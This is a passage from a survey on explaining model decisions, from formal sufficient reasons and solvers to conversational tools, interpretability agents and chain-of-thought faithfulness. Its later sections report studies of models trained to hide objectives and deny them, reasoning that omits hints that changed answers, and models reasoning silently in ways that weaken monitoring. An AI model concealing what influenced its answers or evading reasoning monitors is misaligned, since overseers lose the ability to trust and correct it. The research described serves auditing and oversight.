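| The refused applicant | High debt with no guarantor | Debt; guarantor |
| The same applicant, refused by the stricter lender | High debt; no guarantor | Debt and guarantor together |
| An applicant with steady income, low debt and a guarantor, approved by the first lender | Steady income with low debt; steady income with a guarantor | Income; debt and guarantor together |

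The first two rows show the applicant how many problems she has to fix, which neither SHAP nor its corrected version could.

Each column of the table determines the other. A sufficient reason contains at least one input from every contrastive explanation, and no more inputs than it needs to do so, which makes it a minimal hitting set. If it missed one entirely, all the inputs in that explanation would be free to change, and changing them could alter the output. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons, so a program that has found all the explanations of one kind can work out the other kind without querying the model again. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults.

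### Dropping one input at a time

A person can check eight kinds of applicant by hand, but a network may have more possible inputs than any computer could try. Programs therefore use a solver, which either proves that the output is the same for every input in a given set or finds a counterexample.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate such a proof with a toy three-input network. They fix two inputs at 1 and let the third take any value from 0 to 1. Carrying this range through the layers shows that the predicted class always scores between 46 and 55, while the other class scores between 15 and 22. The prediction can't change, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

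The deletion algorithm uses a solver to find a sufficient reason. It starts with every input fixed and tries to release them one by one. For the refused applicant, it might go as follows:

1. Release income. The lender still refuses in every case, so income stays free.
2. Release debt as well. The solver finds a counterexample, a person with steady income and low debt, so the algorithm fixes debt again.
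3. Release the guarantor instead. The solver finds a person with steady income and a guarantor, so the algorithm fixes this input again.

This leaves high debt and the lack of a guarantor. The algorithm can't test each input separately and drop all those that pass. For the approved applicant in the last row of the table, low debt and the guarantor would each pass, but the lender would refuse the applicant if they had neither.

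The explanation can depend on the order in which the inputs are tested. For the same approved applicant, testing debt first leaves steady income and the guarantor as the explanation, while testing the guarantor first leaves steady income and low debt. The explanations may also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two inputs form a minimal explanation, although a third input would have been enough alone.

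Finding the smallest sufficient reason of all is harder. For neural networks in general, it can take exponentially many solver queries, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026). *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries from exponential to logarithmic for additive models, which give each input its own curve. But Refaeli and colleagues prove that the difficulty returns once terms can combine several inputs, even if the number of inputs per term is capped. Much of the research has therefore concentrated on easier models such as decision trees and linear models (*Unifying Formal Explanations*, 2026), many of which people could read without a solver.

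### How large a network can be

Even a single query takes a lot of computation. Checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient to determine a neural network's output is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. De Palma and colleagues report that proving an explanation contains nothing unnecessary is feasible for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, which are units that apply a simple nonlinear function.

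Their own program, FaVeX, also reuses work from earlier queries. They ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 1,024 pixels each. The standard method counts every pixel the solver can't settle in time as part of the explanation, while the alternative lists those pixels separately.

| ReLUs in the network | Average time per image, standard method | Average time, unsettled pixels listed separately |
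|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 seconds | not reported |
| About 25,000 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The averages for the two larger networks come from only ten and three images, respectively. In those long standard runs, the solver found no counterexamples, so it never showed that any pixel in the explanation was necessary.

The largest of these networks has about 17 million parameters, which De Palma and colleagues describe as small compared with real applications. They also took it from research on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ordinary networks can be hard to analyze at much smaller sizes. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier tool, VeriX, did well on medical data but failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 neurons in each hidden layer.

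For images, these guarantees also cover only small changes to the other pixels, not every value they could take. The tests on CIFAR-10 let each of those pixels change by between 2 and 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255. A pixel outside the explanation might still matter if someone painted over it.

### Weaker guarantees

When FaVeX lists unsettled pixels separately, it sorts the image into three groups: pixels that the solver has proved can vary together without effect, pixels for which it found a counterexample, and unsettled pixels, for which it ran out of time. It lets the unsettled pixels vary while testing the rest, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, the explanations averaged 733 pixels, of which 467 had counterexamples. A counterexample doesn't prove that changing the tested pixel was needed to produce it, because the unsettled pixels were also free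 to change.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, replaces most exact queries with quick upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. If these bounds rule out a different prediction, the guarantee holds for the network itself, but loose bounds can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation. The researchers tested FAME on a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, for which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round removed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation on average. Repeated rounds, each with tighter bounds, took about 32 minutes per image and removed 24 to 47 percent of the pixels, depending on the configuration. More than half of the image therefore remained in the explanation.

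Other methods accept a set that fixes the output only with high probability. "High debt" would then be a 75 percent reason for refusal, because the lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant who have it. This reason is shorter than the exact one but wrong about the fourth kind, who have steady income and a guarantor. Anchors, a well-known example, adds inputs until the prediction holds often enough in a sample of altered cases. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Anchors does not guarantee the size of the set. When Bassan and colleagues compared their method with such heuristics, most of the heuristics' sets were not sufficient.

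Létoffé and colleagues describe another compromise, which requires the set to fix the output for every case in a sample, such as the training data. A computer can check this quickly even for a complex model, but the result guarantees nothing about people outside the sample.

A list of 733 pixels is still unreadable. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) addresses this by looking for sufficient and contrastive sets of named concepts instead of pixels.

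### What the guarantees are about

These methods can answer some questions that nobody prepared for. If the applicant asks whether a guarantor would help someone with low debt and steady income, the lender can run the deletion algorithm for that person and find that the guarantor is irrelevant. More generally, a solver can take any question of the form "Does the output stay the same for all these inputs?", but someone has to translate the applicant's words into that form first, and the solver may not finish in time.

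These answers are exact about how outputs depend on inputs, within the range of changes the solver covered, but they don't describe the steps in between. Two programs whose outputs always match have the same counterfactuals and sufficient reasons, just as they have the same SHAP scores. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a lender can give counterfactuals without conveying the model's internal logic.

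The answers also don't show that a rule is sensible. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who believes that being a Capricorn makes a person more trustworthy. If a lender's model had the same rule, "You would have been approved if you had been born in early January" could be an accurate explanation.

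## Turning free questions into experiments on a model

A solver needs a formal query, but people ask questions in ordinary words. Suppose the refused applicant asks, "Would a guarantor still have helped if I had lost my steady income?" Nobody at the lender prepared for this question, but a clerk can answer it by changing two entries in her file, so that she has a guarantor but no steady income, leaving her debt high, and running the model again. The result is still a refusal, so the answer is no.

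She couldn't have learned this from her attribution scores, because they don't show that the benefit of a guarantor depends on her income. New SHAP scores for the altered applicant would be no better, since the guarantor's score is +1/12 even though having one makes no difference to the decision.

The clerk translated the question into a test and then ran the model. Software can do both.

### The case for conversation

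In 2019 the computer scientists Weld and Bansal argued that explanation should be a conversation. They reasoned that any explanation simple enough to understand leaves something out. The designer can't know which omissions will matter, because a home buyer refused a mortgage and an engineer debugging the model have different concerns. They therefore wanted systems to start with a simple explanation and let users ask for more until satisfied.

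A user might change the foil, ask for more detail about women over 50, or ask which training examples most influenced a decision. In one imagined dialogue, a classifier labels a picture "fish" and explains the label with LIME. The user suspects the classifier is relying on the background and asks for the training pictures that influenced it most. Some of them contain sea anemones, so the user edits the background out of the original picture and runs the classifier again.

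Moore and Swartout's system could handle follow-up questions, but it drew on knowledge that people had written down. Weld and Bansal wanted the answers to come from computations on a learned model. Their dialogue stops when the user is satisfied, but a plausible false answer can also satisfy a user. In the fish dialogue, LIME only approximates the classifier, while the last step tests the classifier itself.

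### Fanoos

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) describes a system that answers questions about a learned model by verification. One test case was a neural network that balances a pole with two hinged segments on a moving cart. The network receives measurements such as the angles of the segments and the position of the cart.

Users don't have complete freedom of wording. They choose one of three forms and fill it with terms from a library:

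- "When do you …?" asks which inputs can lead to a given output.
- "What do you do when …?" asks which outputs can follow from given inputs.
- "What are the circumstances in which …?" can cover inputs and outputs together.

The library for the pole had 78 terms, each with an exact definition. "High", for example, might mean the top tenth of the values in sample data.

Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes, each covering a range of values for every input variable. For each box, it calculates limits that are sure to contain all the network's outputs. If these limits overlap with the outputs in the question, Fanoos splits the box into smaller ones and checks them more closely. It then looks for terms in the library that together describe the boxes it has kept.

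The user can ask Fanoos to make an answer more abstract or less abstract. In one dialogue about the pole, the first answer listed four simple conditions. The broadest was that the cart was near its normal position, which covered about 61 percent of the volume of the relevant boxes. When the user asked for a less abstract answer, Fanoos gave combinations of five or six conditions, and the first combination covered about 12 percent.

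Fanoos's answer to a "When do you …?" question covers every input that can produce the output, but it may also include some that can't, because the calculated limits are loose. If the user adds the word "usually", Fanoos relies on random samples and no longer guarantees that the answer covers every such input. If the lender had a similar system, the clerk could ask, "What do you do when income is unsteady and there is a guarantor?" The reply, "refuse", would apply to every such applicant, not just the one in the clerk's single run.

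Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos in more than 130 simulated dialogues. Its descriptions generally became longer and more specific after requests for less abstraction, and shorter after requests for more. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether a user would understand the descriptions. Fanoos also can't answer a question that doesn't fit the forms or the library until someone extends them.

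### TalkToModel

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, let users type whatever they like. TalkToModel works with classifiers for tabular data. A language model translates each question into a small query language, and ordinary software then runs the query. The applicant's question might become:

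select this applicant → set steady income to "no" → set guarantor to "yes" → predict

TalkToModel's query language has about two dozen operations. Some select people or change their data, while others compute predictions, find patterns in the model's errors, search for counterfactuals or define terms. Because operations can be combined, the designers don't have to foresee each question. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by 10. The system runs the model on both versions of the data and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 percent. Two operations retrieve the previous selection or command, so the user can then ask about "these people".

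When a user asks what a change would do, TalkToModel reruns the model, so the impossibility theorem for attribution scores doesn't apply. But it uses such scores when a user asks which inputs matter most. By default, it computes SHAP scores and several sets of LIME scores with different settings, then picks the set whose top-ranked inputs affect the prediction most when perturbed slightly. This is sensible, but the best of these sets may still be misleading.

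The translation step can also go wrong. To test it, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, had crowd workers rephrase them, and counted a translation as correct only if it exactly matched the intended query. The table shows the percentage of correct translations for their recommended translator, a version of the language model T5.

| Dataset | Combinations of operations seen in training | New combinations | All questions |
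|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 74.6 | 44.6 | 63.5 |
| Repeat offending (COMPAS) | 76.9 | 24.1 | 66.4 |
| Diabetes | 84.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 |

The new combinations are the closest this test comes to unanticipated questions. The translator got at least half of them wrong on two of the three datasets and barely half right on the third. T5 dates from around 2020, and a current language model would probably do much better. But even a better translator can't express a question if the language it translates into has no operation for it.

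TalkToModel also keeps the translator within the query language by setting the probability of every ungrammatical continuation to zero. This stops the software from crashing on an invalid query, but an unsupported question can turn into a valid query for something else. If the applicant asked whether it was fair to require a guarantor, she might get a score for how important the guarantor was. TalkToModel's replies come from templates that usually restate what it computed, so an attentive user could notice the substitution.

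Slack and colleagues found that their language could express 30 of 31 standard questions taken from a list by Liao and colleagues. They had left out questions they considered beyond the system's scope, such as how other people had fared with it. The result therefore shows that the language covers known questions well, but it is weak evidence of how well the language covers others.

In a user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with machine learning training answered questions about a diabetes model, using TalkToModel for half of them and a conventional dashboard for the other half. With TalkToModel, the healthcare workers answered 86 percent of the questions, and 92 percent of those answers were correct. With the dashboard, they answered 75 percent, and 66 percent of those answers were correct. Median time per question, measured over the whole study, was 76 seconds with TalkToModel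 and 159 seconds with the dashboard. But the researchers had chosen questions that both tools could answer. A typical question was whether glucose was more important than age for a certain prediction, and an answer counted as correct if it matched what the software reported. The study is good evidence that conversation makes explanation tools easier to use, but it didn't test whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

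### Agents that choose their own tests

A language model can also write the tests. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system for investigating networks that process images. Its core is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles text and images. Given a question, GPT-4V writes short Python programs that generate or edit pictures, run the network on them and record the results. It then uses the results to choose the next experiment.

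MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one investigation, in which a user asked what a particular neuron detects:

1. MAIA retrieved the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly. They showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks.
2. It formed several hypotheses: the neuron might respond to facial expressions, to chins or to neckties.
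3. It created and edited pictures to test each one separately. In one test, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face.
4. The neuron's activation rose, which favored neckties over the other two hypotheses.

The chins and the ties appeared together in the photographs, so the photographs alone couldn't have settled the matter. Changing one and leaving the other alone separated their effects.

To find out how often such descriptions are right, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons whose behavior they knew. Some responded to a single concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with each neuron's known behavior. They preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73 percent of comparisons with an earlier system, which labels neurons in a single pass, and in 53 percent of comparisons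 with human experts.

MAIA's findings also helped repair a model. The researchers had trained a network to recognize four breeds of dog from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dog rather than the background. A classifier that used only these neurons was right 83.7 percent of the time on pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network.

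MAIA still needed human supervision because it sometimes confirmed a wrong first guess or drew conclusions from very few pictures, and the image editor didn't always make the requested change. To reduce bias toward its first guess, MAIA could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier hypotheses. Experiments also require more resources than labeling in one pass. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of features but feasible for a handful.

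### Investigating language models

Later agents run similar loops on language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses such a loop to test hypotheses about a model's internal features. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 study the components of circuits that human researchers had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, wrote prompts to test them, and revised them. With one of its tools, it could replace a component's output with the value from a different prompt to see whether the model's answer changed. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component.

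Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but so did those that a language model wrote in one pass from a fixed set of results. Agreement is also weak evidence that the experiments worked, because Claude had apparently memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues.

Models with deliberately hidden behavior allow a stricter test, because the right answer is known and isn't in the investigator's training data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Anthropic then developed agents for the same kind of work and introduced them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025).

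AuditBench extends the test to 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. Questioning a model about its behavior would therefore reveal little, so the investigator has to compare how it behaves in different situations. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. The investigator, an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

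With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most helpful added tool generated varied text openings and had the target model continue them outside the chat format, which raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Success also depended on how the target model was trained. On the models hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

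Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed because it never triggered the behavior. For example, it rarely noticed the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers until a tool made the target model write messages as if it were a user. Some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing researchers from different companies. In other cases, the agent saw the evidence but misread it. One target became more cheerful as conversations went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it reported that the model was flattering its users.

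The researchers conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. This is encouraging for the loan applicant, whose question already names the two facts to change. Answering "Is there anything odd about this model?" is much harder, because the agent has to think of the hypothesis itself.

These rates depend on the investigator, and stronger agents may do better. In a task from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents learn to probe an unfamiliar machine with a hidden internal state and predict its outputs. Claude Code running Opus 5 reached the top score by its second attempt on average, although the machine is far simpler than a language model. The hidden behaviors in AuditBench may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because the researchers instilled them with narrow extra training.

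### What a set of runs can establish

Each run shows what the model outputs for one input, but software can still translate the question into the wrong test or generalize from too few results. Suppose an agent tests how a guarantor affects a lender's model, using ten applicants who all have steady income and high debt. The model approves each of them with a guarantor and refuses them without one. The agent concludes that guarantors help people with high debt, which fits every run but is wrong for anyone without a steady income.

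More runs help, but they can still miss rare exceptions. If a rule affects a share p of applicants, the probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A thousand tests will miss a rule that affects one applicant in 1,000 about 37 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 3,000 tests. Fanoos can rule out such exceptions for small models by covering every input. For larger models, Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA finds no evidence of it.

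Tests of inputs and outputs also don't reveal the steps in between. MAIA's bow tie test showed what activates a neuron, but not what the rest of the network does with the signal. Experiments that intervene on internal components come closer to revealing those steps, but they also use a sample of inputs. Earlier researchers had described a component in one circuit as attending to the previous word or word fragment. When Haklay and colleagues checked that component on 150 other texts, it attended most to the previous word or fragment in only 42 percent of cases. The original description may have been true of the prompts the earlier researchers used, so a user who asks about a different text needs to know which prompts those were.

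## Language models that explain themselves

An agent like MAIA has to work out which experiment would answer a question, but when the system under study is a language model, the user can ask it directly. Suppose the lender uses a language model to decide on loans. If the refused applicant asks whether a guarantor would have helped, or whether her street address counted against her, the model will reply in fluent English, and no designer has to foresee the question. Unlike MYCIN's answers, the reply doesn't come from a record of what the program did, so it may be false.

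### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

Two kinds of text can look like a language model's explanation of its answer. A chain of thought comes before the final answer. Because the model predicts each word from all the words so far, this reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer and can change it. A self-explanation comes after the answer, when a user requests it, so it can't have influenced that answer. The model generates it by predicting what text should follow the question and its answer, which makes it a post hoc explanation.

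Training shapes the reasoning of ordinary language models and reasoning models differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when an ordinary model reasons step by step because it was prompted to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Reasoning models are trained further with reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. This favors reasoning that helps the model reach good answers, but not necessarily reasoning that a person would find clear or complete.

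When developers train a model to explain its outputs, they usually can't reward an explanation for being true, because they don't know the model's actual reasons. They can reward only what a reader can judge, such as whether the explanation sounds sensible. Training then selects for plausibility, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

Further training can also make a chain of thought less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this might happen. Developers may penalize reasoning that a monitoring program flags, or accidentally let the reasoning affect the grade. Even if they grade only the answer, what the network learns about how an answer should look can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

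### Planting a hint

Researchers who don't know a model's real reason for an answer can supply one themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. In the examples at the start of the prompt, the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

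Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought isn't a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

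Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. It used 498 questions from two tests of academic knowledge, each with four options, and went as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, which the experimenter has picked at random.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, count the hint as an influence.
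4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. Two automatic judges assessed the 10,276 influenced cases. The first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. The second searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

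| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag labeled as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| "The automatic grader expects this option" | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| "Someone got this from the answer key without authorization" | 79.4 | 88.4 |

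The two judges disagree most on the cases involving the professor. The models almost always mentioned the professor's opinion, but in nearly half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 found that their reasoning didn't depend on it. A model might note what the professor believes and then build its own argument for the same wrong answer. Whether that counts as an honest report depends partly on the definition, and the overall rate is 69.7 or 82.6 percent depending on which definition is used.

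The rates also varied between models, from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size explained very little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful DeepSeek-R1 is, and the figures are more useful for comparing models and hints within one experiment.

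Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is often all that a user sees. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though final answers are also much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, the loan applicant would read a paragraph about her debt and never learn of the remark about her address.

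Hint tests detect one kind of failure, the omission of a known influence. A chain of thought can omit a hint and still contain only steps that the model used. If the lender's model used the applicant's debt and her address but mentioned only the debt, its explanation would be incomplete but not false. It would still mislead her about whether to contest the decision.

The test also works only when hints influence the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less with stronger models, which leaves researchers few cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

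### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A researcher can alter the chain of thought, rather than add something to the question, and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models, then had the models finish from there.

Suppose the lender's model writes, "Her income is steady. Her debt is high. She has no guarantor," and then refuses the loan. A tester changes the last sentence to "She has a guarantor" and lets the model continue. If it now approves the loan, the sentence affects the decision. If it still refuses, the model may be taking the fact from the application instead of from the text it wrote, or the refusal may have been determined before it wrote anything.

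Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found the effect of written reasoning on the answer varied substantially from task to task, so a model can depend on its reasoning in one subject and hardly use it in another. Barez and colleagues cite the study by Lanham and colleagues as evidence that explanations became less faithful as models got larger.

If a tester deletes a step and the answer stays the same, that step may still have contributed to the original answer, because language models often have several routes to the same result. Barez and colleagues describe a "Hydra effect", in which another route takes over when researchers block one. A changed answer is better evidence, but it shows only that the text had some influence, not that it included everything that did. The answer may also change because the altered text is so unlike the model's usual writing that the model behaves oddly.

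Some chains of thought are inconsistent enough to show, without any tampering, that the answer came from something other than the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 centimeters. The model may incorrectly calculate the third side as 16, then a few lines later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and reach the correct perimeter of 30 without mentioning a correction. Arcuschin and colleagues documented silent corrections like this, as well as correct solutions to competition problems that contained unsound logical leaps.

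Other evidence suggests that writing before answering can help even when the words mean nothing. Pfau and colleagues trained models that could solve certain problems only if they first produced a string of filler such as dots. Each extra symbol gives the network another round of computation, so some of the benefit of a real chain of thought may come from the added computation rather than the content of the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of activations that found models that had fixed their answer early but kept writing reasoning that didn't affect it.

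### Predicting answers to altered questions

Neither kind of test measures what a reader gains from an explanation. An explanation that correctly describes how a model decides should help readers predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

A reader who knows only that the model refused the applicant in the earlier example may expect it to refuse a second applicant who is identical except for having a guarantor. If the model has explained that the first applicant had high debt and no guarantor, the reader will probably expect it to approve the second. The tester then runs the model on the second applicant to see which prediction is right.

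Mayne and colleagues did this on a large scale. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions in plain English, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For each question, they looked in the same dataset for real cases that differed in at most two facts, which gave 7,000 pairs. They then had 18 models answer and explain themselves, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models played the part of the reader. Each predicted the answer to the second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

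(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the readers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is 9/30, or 30 percent. A score of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. Explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Using the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users led to the same conclusion.

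The models could not reach a perfect score because they sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score for two of them by asking each question many times. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent when the most it could have scored was 77.8 percent, and Gemma-3-27B scored 34.9 percent when the most it could have scored was 91.0 percent, so most of each model's shortfall from a perfect score was not due to randomness.

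Averages also hide explanations that mislead readers. Mayne and colleagues found that an explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 percent for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, even though its stated principle didn't mention sex and implied that it would let the car continue again.

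Scores were lowest on the moral dilemmas dataset, averaging 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on questions about diabetes. Concealment doesn't seem to explain most of the failures, though models may have learned to describe their moral choices in acceptable terms. When models predicted someone's income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most important facts.

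The score measures whether an explanation fits a model's outputs. Like SHAP scores and counterfactuals, it can't reveal the steps the model took to reach them. It applies most naturally to questions with a few fixed answers, and extending it to free text remains an open problem. But an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs an explanation that predicts outputs.

The readers in this experiment were language models. Hong and Roth also tested human users in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), asking them to predict a model's behavior before and after seeing its explanations. According to Mayne and colleagues, those results were also positive.

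### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that about a quarter treated them as a way of interpreting the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did. They object that a chain of thought can't be relied on for this without further checks. They want the stated reasons to be sound, to affect the answer and to include every relevant factor that affected it.

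Requiring soundness seems a mistake if the aim is to find out what a model did, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision must include the bad inference. The other two requirements are harder to dismiss, and the experiments with hints and altered reasoning show that models often fail to meet them.

Barez and colleagues also argue that the architecture is one cause of these failures. A transformer processes information in many components at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of steps, so it can describe at most one of several routes that contributed to the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying digits, but it had computed the sum partly by other means. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from smaller models. Their argument does show that a chain of thought is an incomplete record,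 but every useful explanation is incomplete, and an omission matters only if the reader needed the missing information.

The main counterargument is that a model usually has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before producing the next word. Suppose the lender's model must add up 200 payments before comparing them with the applicant's income. If it can't do this within its layers, it has to write down intermediate totals and read them back, so changing one of those totals would change the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* likewise observes that prompting models to think aloud increases the share of the relevant computation that takes place in language.

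*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) identifies a gap in this argument by distinguishing process, meaning the steps a model took or the topics it considered, from influence, meaning why it gave a certain answer. The lender's model may have to write out its totals to reach a decision, which would make them a faithful record of the arithmetic. But it doesn't have to write that it checked this applicant's payments more strictly because of her address. The necessity argument therefore supports trusting the steps of a long calculation more than it supports trusting a model's stated reason for its answer.

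It also depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that is changing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems open to monitoring are weakening. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that in AISI's tests, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was for problems estimated to take a student about 6 minutes. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

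OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning out to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can do more of this unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also increase it. If this holds, the ability will probably keep growing as models improve. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described the lack of such control as reassuring.

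Developers may instead be able to train models to make their reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no monitoring program, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, and monitoring became easier in all three. However, text can be informative about an answer without giving the reasons for it. A chain of thought containing only the word "refuse" would remove all uncertainty about the decision without explaining it to the applicant.

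### Self-explanations and self-knowledge

A model's explanation could help a reader predict its behavior even if the model had no special knowledge of itself. For example, any sensible account of why a lender might refuse someone with high debt would help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Models | Score with their own explanations (%) | Score with another model's explanations (%) |
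|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
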